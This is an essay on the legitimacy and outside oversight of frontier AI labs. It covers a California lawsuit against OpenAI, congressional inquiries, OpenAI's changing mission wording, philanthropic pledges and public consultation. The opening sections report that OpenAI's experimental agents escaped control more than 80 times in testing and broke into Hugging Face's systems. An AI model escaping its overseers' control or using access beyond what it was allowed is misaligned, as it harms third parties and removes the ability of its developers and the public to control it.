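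The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI later admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number alone doesn't show how serious the other incidents were, and the state says OpenAI has refused to give details.

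According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This allegation raises doubts about the 2025 agreement, in which OpenAI promised to give the attorney general "timely information about its operations". If the meetings under that agreement had worked, the state should not have needed a subpoena to learn about the escapes. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major lab had experienced.

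The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (an activity that harms the community at large, such as polluting a river), but no charity law. Bonta could have brought the same kind of case against Google or Meta, and he wrote that OpenAI must develop its models safely "like any business".

The mission may still matter indirectly. Part of the case is the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices, and the more a lab talks about safety, the more statements prosecutors can compare with its conduct. This also applies to Anthropic and does not depend on either lab's legal form.

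California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure places to test models, and that the penalties would be $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, the total could be vastly larger. Either way, an order to change its testing would probably matter more.

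At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued first, and its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the case as one about deceptive practices. The case concerns what the company told its customers, not the non-profit's mission.

### Inquiries in Congress and other states

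Congress has looked more closely at whether OpenAI's leaders profit from its decisions. On 8 May 2026, during Musk's trial, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest, including a reported proposal for OpenAI to invest about $500 million in Helion, a fusion company Altman partly owns, at more than six times its earlier valuation. The committee asked for a briefing and for documents going back to 2015, including the records of the board committee that reviews such conflicts. It set a deadline of 22 May, but the letter did not legally compel an answer.

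The *OpenAI Report Card* still listed this inquiry in late October but mentioned no findings. The committee cannot make Altman sell his shares, but it says it may use what it learns to propose new laws on conflicts of interest and audits at non-profits.

Republican attorneys general took the same concern to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* counted six, and the Report Card later counted ten. The attorneys general worry that state pension funds will end up owning OpenAI shares through index funds after it lists. The SEC can demand documents under oath and sue, so this request could have more effect than the committee's letter. But the SEC's job is to protect investors. It also normally keeps investigations confidential, so the public may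 not know for years whether it opened one.

Other officials have asked about the Hugging Face attack:

- House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, explains that they also wanted AI executives to testify under oath, which only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange.
- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened a subcommittee inquiry on 9 September. He called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless" and wanted answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.
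- Iowa's attorney general leads a group of 15 states seeking information from the company, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

None of these inquiries had produced public findings by late November. Officials also have incomplete information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, although OpenAI had said that the model mainly responsible was for internal research, not release.

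### Can anyone outside stop a release?

| Route | Who decides to use it | What they know | How fast it has been | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | An elected official | What OpenAI reports, plus whatever a subpoena produces | Four months from the attack to a lawsuit | Only with a court order |
| Foundation director | One director, if a court grants standing | The most, especially on the safety committee | No case yet | With a court order, or through the safety committee without one |
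| Donor | The donor | Little until the court makes the lab disclose documents | 21 months from the federal suit to the verdict | Unlikely |
| PBC shareholders | Holders of $2 million of stock if listed, or 2% if not | Company filings and some board records | No case yet about a lab's mission | Only with a court order, which would be hard to get |
| Congress | Mainly the majority party's committee chairs | What the lab sends, unless a committee issues a subpoena | Weeks to ask, with no findings after months | No, unless it passes a law |

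A court can act faster than this, issuing a temporary order within days if somebody shows that serious harm is about to happen. But someone outside the lab would need to know about the danger before the launch and have evidence that would persuade a judge with no training in AI. The 2025 agreement doesn't help much, because it requires no notice of releases.

Employees are more likely to have the evidence. They have no standing to enforce the mission, but they can tell an attorney general what they have seen, and Bonta's office has asked anyone with information to come forward. They will be less willing to do so if they could lose their jobs. At the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI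 released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks later, the day after California sued.

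## What could entitle a private lab to act for humanity?

If outsiders can rarely stop a lab's decisions, the lab needs another way to justify making them. In November 2025 an interviewer on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one," he said. "Honestly, no one." He added that he wanted regulation partly because he was uncomfortable with so few people making these decisions.

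People call power legitimate to mean either that others accept it or that there are good reasons to accept it. Often only one of these is true. A popular dictator is widely accepted but has no right to rule. A judge may be right to free an innocent but hated defendant even if the whole town opposes her.

### Do people trust AI companies?

Surveys can only measure acceptance, and for AI companies it is low. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among AI experts the figure was 55%, so ignorance of the technology doesn't fully explain the public's doubts. Pew also found that 62% of the public had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Bentley University and Gallup found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2025, up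 from 21% in 2023.

These surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face. Their questions covered companies in general, so they can't show whether people trust a lab with a public mission more than a lab without one.

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, but using it doesn't mean agreeing to let OpenAI decide how much risk everybody should run. Someone who asks it for a recipe has shown only that she finds it useful, so the number of users is not a better measure of acceptance than a survey.

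In *Power and AI* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar writes about the other kind of legitimacy. People who control AI systems can help or harm others directly, change their options, and influence what they believe and want. Lazar thinks this power needs justification because it threatens people's freedom, their standing as equals and their ability to govern themselves together. He asks what the power is for, how its holders use it and whether they are the right people to hold it.

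A good answer to one of these questions doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. Suppose a man catches a burglar, gives him a fair trial in his garage and locks him up for as long as a court would have. The man had no right to do this, even though the burglar got the punishment he deserved.

### Does a lawful business need a mandate?

The simplest defence of the labs is that they don't have to answer Lazar's questions, just as a bakery doesn't have to hold a vote before it opens. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if people acquire things fairly and trade them voluntarily, nobody else has grounds to complain about the result. On this view, if voters dislike what AI companies do, they can elect politicians who will pass laws against it, and until then the companies are free to carry on.

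This works well for selling a chatbot to a willing customer, but much less well for risks to people who never bought anything. Hugging Face, for example, didn't agree to let OpenAI's agents into its systems. Nozick himself thought that people could sometimes prohibit activities that endanger others if they compensated those disadvantaged by the prohibition. David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made a similar distinction when he called the dangers Anthropic described to investors "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" rather than an ordinary technology risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

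The appeal to elected politicians also leaves out most of humanity. An American who wants stricter rules can at least vote for candidates who support them, but a Kenyan can't vote for the Congress that would have to restrain OpenAI.

On this defence, a mission-bound lab is entitled to build AI in the same way Meta is, by obeying the law and finding customers. That may be enough, but then its mission gives it no extra claim on the trust of regulators or the public. The labs generally want that extra claim, and they offer four reasons why they should have it.

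### Good results

The first type of claim is that the labs' work will turn out well for everyone. The founding argument, that somebody will lead and so it should be a careful lab, is a claim of this type, as is OpenAI's mission statement. OpenAI has changed the statement in its tax filings, and critics have put great weight on the removal of one word.

| Filing | Aim | "Safely"? | Financial return |
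|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 application for tax exemption | To advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | No | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| Return for 2022 | To build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes | The same phrase |
| Return for 2024 | To ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" | No | Not mentioned |

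The first wording comes from TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance* and the second from BOOM, an Indian news site that republished an article by Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University. Ebrahim noticed the latest change in a tax return that OpenAI released in November 2025. Fortune (2026) then wrongly reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing. OpenAI did not use the word in the goal it gave the IRS in 2016, but Simon Willison, a programmer who compared the returns, found that the early ones included the aim of helping the world build "safe AI technology".

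The deletion of "safely" is weaker evidence that OpenAI changed its views on safety than the headlines suggested. OpenAI took the shorter sentence from its 2018 Charter, so it had been describing its mission that way for years. Its agreements with the attorneys general also still refer to safety. The deletion of the phrase about financial return seems more significant to me, because OpenAI could no longer honestly make that claim.

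In its 2016 application, OpenAI told the IRS that it had no plans to help develop "commercial products or equipment", and it promised to make its research freely available. Its research plans at the time included an AI that could play many games and a robot that did housework.

The current wording commits OpenAI to an outcome that nobody can check in advance, and it is unclear what would count as success. If AI cures a disease and puts a million call-centre workers out of work, humanity has probably gained overall, but not everyone has benefited.

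Anthropic is more candid with its investors. In the filing, it says that its structure could lead to decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times. It also tells investors, in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Lawyers routinely put such sentences in prospectuses because investors can sue over false promises. Still, a company that can't promise a result has trouble claiming that the result entitles it to act for humanity.

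Anthropic will also largely judge its own performance. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell worries that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" may sincerely believe they are helping humanity but never ask the right questions. Anthropic plans to publish a report on its progress towards the mission, which will be more useful if outsiders choose some of the measures.

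Good results can sometimes excuse acting without permission. Someone who breaks down a door to rescue a child from a fire has done nothing wrong. The labs could say that AI is a similar emergency and they can't wait for the world to agree. But the rescuer leaves when the fire brigade arrives, so a lab that appeals to an emergency ought to say when it would hand over its decisions, and to whom.

### Expertise and good intentions

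The second reason is that the labs understand AI better than anyone else and care about using it well. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's founders described the company to prospective shareholders as "a deeply values-driven organization". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the prospectus suggests that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with the risks. When Anthropic appointed Ben Bernanke to its Trust, Daniela Amodei said the company had a "dual responsibility" to understand AI's economic effects and to act on them.

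The philosopher Joseph Raz offered the best theory for this kind of claim in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought that a person has authority over you if you would do better, by your own reasons, to follow her instructions than to rely on your own judgment. For example, a patient who wants to recover should normally take the dose her doctor prescribes. Raz excluded matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. A doctor has no authority to choose your husband, even if she knows who would make you a good one.

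Some of a lab's decisions pass Raz's test. For example, its researchers know far better than the public how to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. But suppose they find that releasing the model would add a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe and speed up cancer research by two years. Their machine-learning expertise doesn't make them any better than a nurse at judging whether the benefit justifies the risk.

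David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know more should therefore have power. His answer to the expert, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Daniela Amodei moves rather quickly from knowledge to power when she describes a dual responsibility. Studying how AI affects jobs requires expertise, but that expertise doesn't entitle a lab to decide who should bear the losses, which is an ordinary political decision.

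Good intentions are also hard for outsiders to see. Mowshowitz found the founders' prospectus less idealistic than their reputation and thought they were "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". They may only have wanted to avoid frightening investors, but the public then has to guess whether they meant what they told shareholders or what they had told everyone else.

### Sharing the gains

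The third reason is easier to check because it involves money. Both labs say the public will share in their success and have promised very large sums.

| Promise | Size | Paid or approved so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's assets | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | About $41 million granted in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants for 2026 | At least $1 billion | $1 billion approved by early December, with several hundred million dollars paid |
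| OpenAI Foundation's October 2025 pledge | $25 billion | No time frame |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price | No timetable |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price | No published total |

By Slashdot's figures, the Foundation's 2025 grants came to about 0.025% of its assets. Its rate of giving in 2026 is far higher and is a fairer guide. The figures for approvals and payments come from the Chinese news site ifeng's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

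Giving had collapsed before that. WTOP News reports that the non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit company, though some of the fall must reflect research moving to the new company. In September 2025, Taylor promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the non-profit's resources would grow with the business, and announced $50 million for AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity. That programme made up nearly all of the year's giving, with $40.5 million going to 208 non-profits, an average of about $195,000 each, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

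The $25 billion is meant for health research and for what Transformer quotes as "practical technical solutions for AI resilience". At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to spend. That pace might be reasonable for medical research, but it is slow for an organisation that thinks AI will transform society much sooner.

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced a public benefit fund that it said would be a wholly owned limited liability company, so the shares will not go to an independent charity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that none of the fund's equity will pay for lobbying or political donations, and that Anthropic has not yet explained how it will govern the fund. Beneficiaries might be non-profits or "specific populations" that could receive money directly, a phrase from a company post quoted in The New Indian Express' *Anthropic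 commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

The board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises 50% above an undisclosed baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold rise would allow five additions and bring the total to 15%. But Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that these additions are discretionary and that the original 5% needed stockholders' approval.

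A pledge like the founders' is normally a public promise that the person who made it can revise or abandon, and Anthropic has announced nothing that would stop the founders from doing so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told WFTV that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks AI's donors may give faster because they believe the stakes are so high. If fulfilled, the pledges, together with the fund and a scheme that matches employees' donations, would put roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes, which is far more than most rich founders promise.

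Smaller gifts can also serve the business. Fortune (2026) describes Claude Corps, a programme in which Anthropic pays people to work at non-profits and gives each of at least 400 host organisations $10,000 and free use of Claude. The charities may benefit a great deal, and some will presumably become customers.

### Why giving money away is not sharing power

The labs' donations can help people without giving them a say in what the labs do. If a landlord owns every house in a village and gives half the rent to the village school, the parents are better off, but he still decides who lives where and can stop paying if they annoy him. Similarly, a charity that receives $195,000 from the OpenAI Foundation gets no vote on whether OpenAI should release its next model, and it may hesitate to criticise the decision.

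People who might receive money from Anthropic's new fund will have no power over the company either. As Anthropic noted when it explained its Trust, the rights to elect, remove and sue directors normally belong only to stockholders.

If Anthropic paid $75 billion in tax, elected politicians would decide how to spend it, and voters could vote them out for spending it badly. When the company puts the same sum into its own fund, its managers choose the causes, and although they may choose better than Congress would, the public has no way to remove them if they choose worse.

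Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, developed this objection in *Just Giving* (2018), arguing that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power that donors direct with little accountability and governments subsidise through tax breaks. Americans used to be more suspicious of it. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation before the First World War, he met so much opposition that he offered to cap its assets at $100 million and let a group of public officials and university presidents veto its trustees. Congress still refused, and he got his charter from New York State in 1913. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has offered any public official a veto over who sits on its supervising body.

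Reich thinks foundations can be justified in a democracy if they pay for long, risky experiments that companies find unprofitable and politicians find unpopular. If an experiment works, voters can decide whether to adopt it more widely. This defence fits the OpenAI Foundation's grants for Alzheimer's research, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's main business, because releasing a powerful model is an experiment on people who had no chance to refuse it.

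The recipients can be glad of the cash and still want some control over a technology that may take their jobs. A poor family forced to choose would probably, and reasonably, prefer $500 to a vote on a safety policy, but nobody has to choose. GiveDirectly, a charity that hopes to receive some of the new AI wealth, sends poor households cash and lets them decide how to use it, which gives them a real say over their own lives.

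### Asking the public

The fourth reason is that the labs listen to the public. In 2016, Altman described an ambitious version of this idea to *The New Yorker*. He said that if he were outside OpenAI, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI was therefore planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, but it never created the board.

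In May 2023, OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in what it called democratic inputs to AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One of the winners, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked roughly 500 Americans how ChatGPT should answer difficult personal questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked them what a wise answer would pay attention to, which was easier to agree on than abortion itself.

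OpenAI had said from the start that the experiments would not bind it. In January 2024 it formed a small team to build on them. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and found that they mostly agreed with its existing rules. Where they disagreed, it changed some rules and kept others.

Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on what people said. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. The participants proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic kept those with support across different groups of voters, then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own.

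The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's version was about as capable as the other model and showed less social bias in testing. Ordinary people wrote workable rules, which is decent evidence that AI is not too technical for them.

But this was an experiment, and Anthropic trained the model it sold on its own list. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to that list. Its staff wrote the much longer constitution that replaced the list in January 2026, after asking outside experts for comments. The method also avoided the hardest questions. Anthropic left out a proposal that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights because participants were split on it. Leaving out divisive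 proposals is a sensible way to write rules for a chatbot, but politics exists largely to deal with such disagreements.

**OpenAI's 2025 commission** was a temporary group of advisers, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta, that OpenAI appointed while negotiating its restructuring. According to WTOP News, the group's guidance was non-binding and concerned the non-profit's philanthropy. It recommended that OpenAI give the non-profit far more resources and consult communities extensively about how AI was affecting them. OpenAI greatly increased the non-profit's giving, although it had other reasons to do so.

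Meanwhile, OpenAI, its investors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were discussing who would control the company. The advisers could talk about how to spend the charity's money, but they weren't deciding how much power the charity would keep. Voters in both states had some influence over that question because they elect their attorneys general, whose legal authority meant OpenAI could not treat their views as merely advisory.

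In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein put consultation halfway up her scale, among the forms she called tokenism. People can speak, but they have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. That label is a bit harsh on the labs, which did change some things in response. But they asked people how a chatbot should talk and which causes a charity should fund, and have not let the public decide whether they should build a more dangerous model or how long they should wait before releasing it.

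### Should the public own part of the labs?

When Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk suggested "giving the shares directly to the public". At the offer price, 5% of Anthropic would be worth about $280 per American adult, or $9 per person worldwide. The shares would carry some votes, but the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so the new owners could not outvote them.

Altman proposed a much larger transfer in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, to a fund owned by all adult citizens. At its offer price, Anthropic would owe about $37.5 billion a year, so within two years it would hand over as much as it has promised its own fund. After ten years, if nobody sold their shares, citizens would own about 22% of the company. Unlike the founders' pledges, the tax would not depend on continued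 generosity.

Even a large public stake may not give the public much say. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chip maker Intel. It took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. A government that owns shares in a lab may also hesitate to pass a safety law that would lower their value.

A golden share has nearly the opposite effect, because it gives its holder a veto over certain decisions and need not carry a claim on profits. The US government got one in US Steel in June 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker. The share lets the president block moves such as shifting production abroad. A golden share in a frontier lab could let a public body halt the release of a dangerous model without giving that body a financial interest in the release.

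The difficulty would be deciding who holds this power. A president who held it could also use it to punish a lab that refused, as Anthropic did, to let the military use its model without restrictions. An independent agency would be safer, though people outside the United States would still have no say in its decisions. But Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons and let courts review them, which is more than either lab now does when it decides to release a model.
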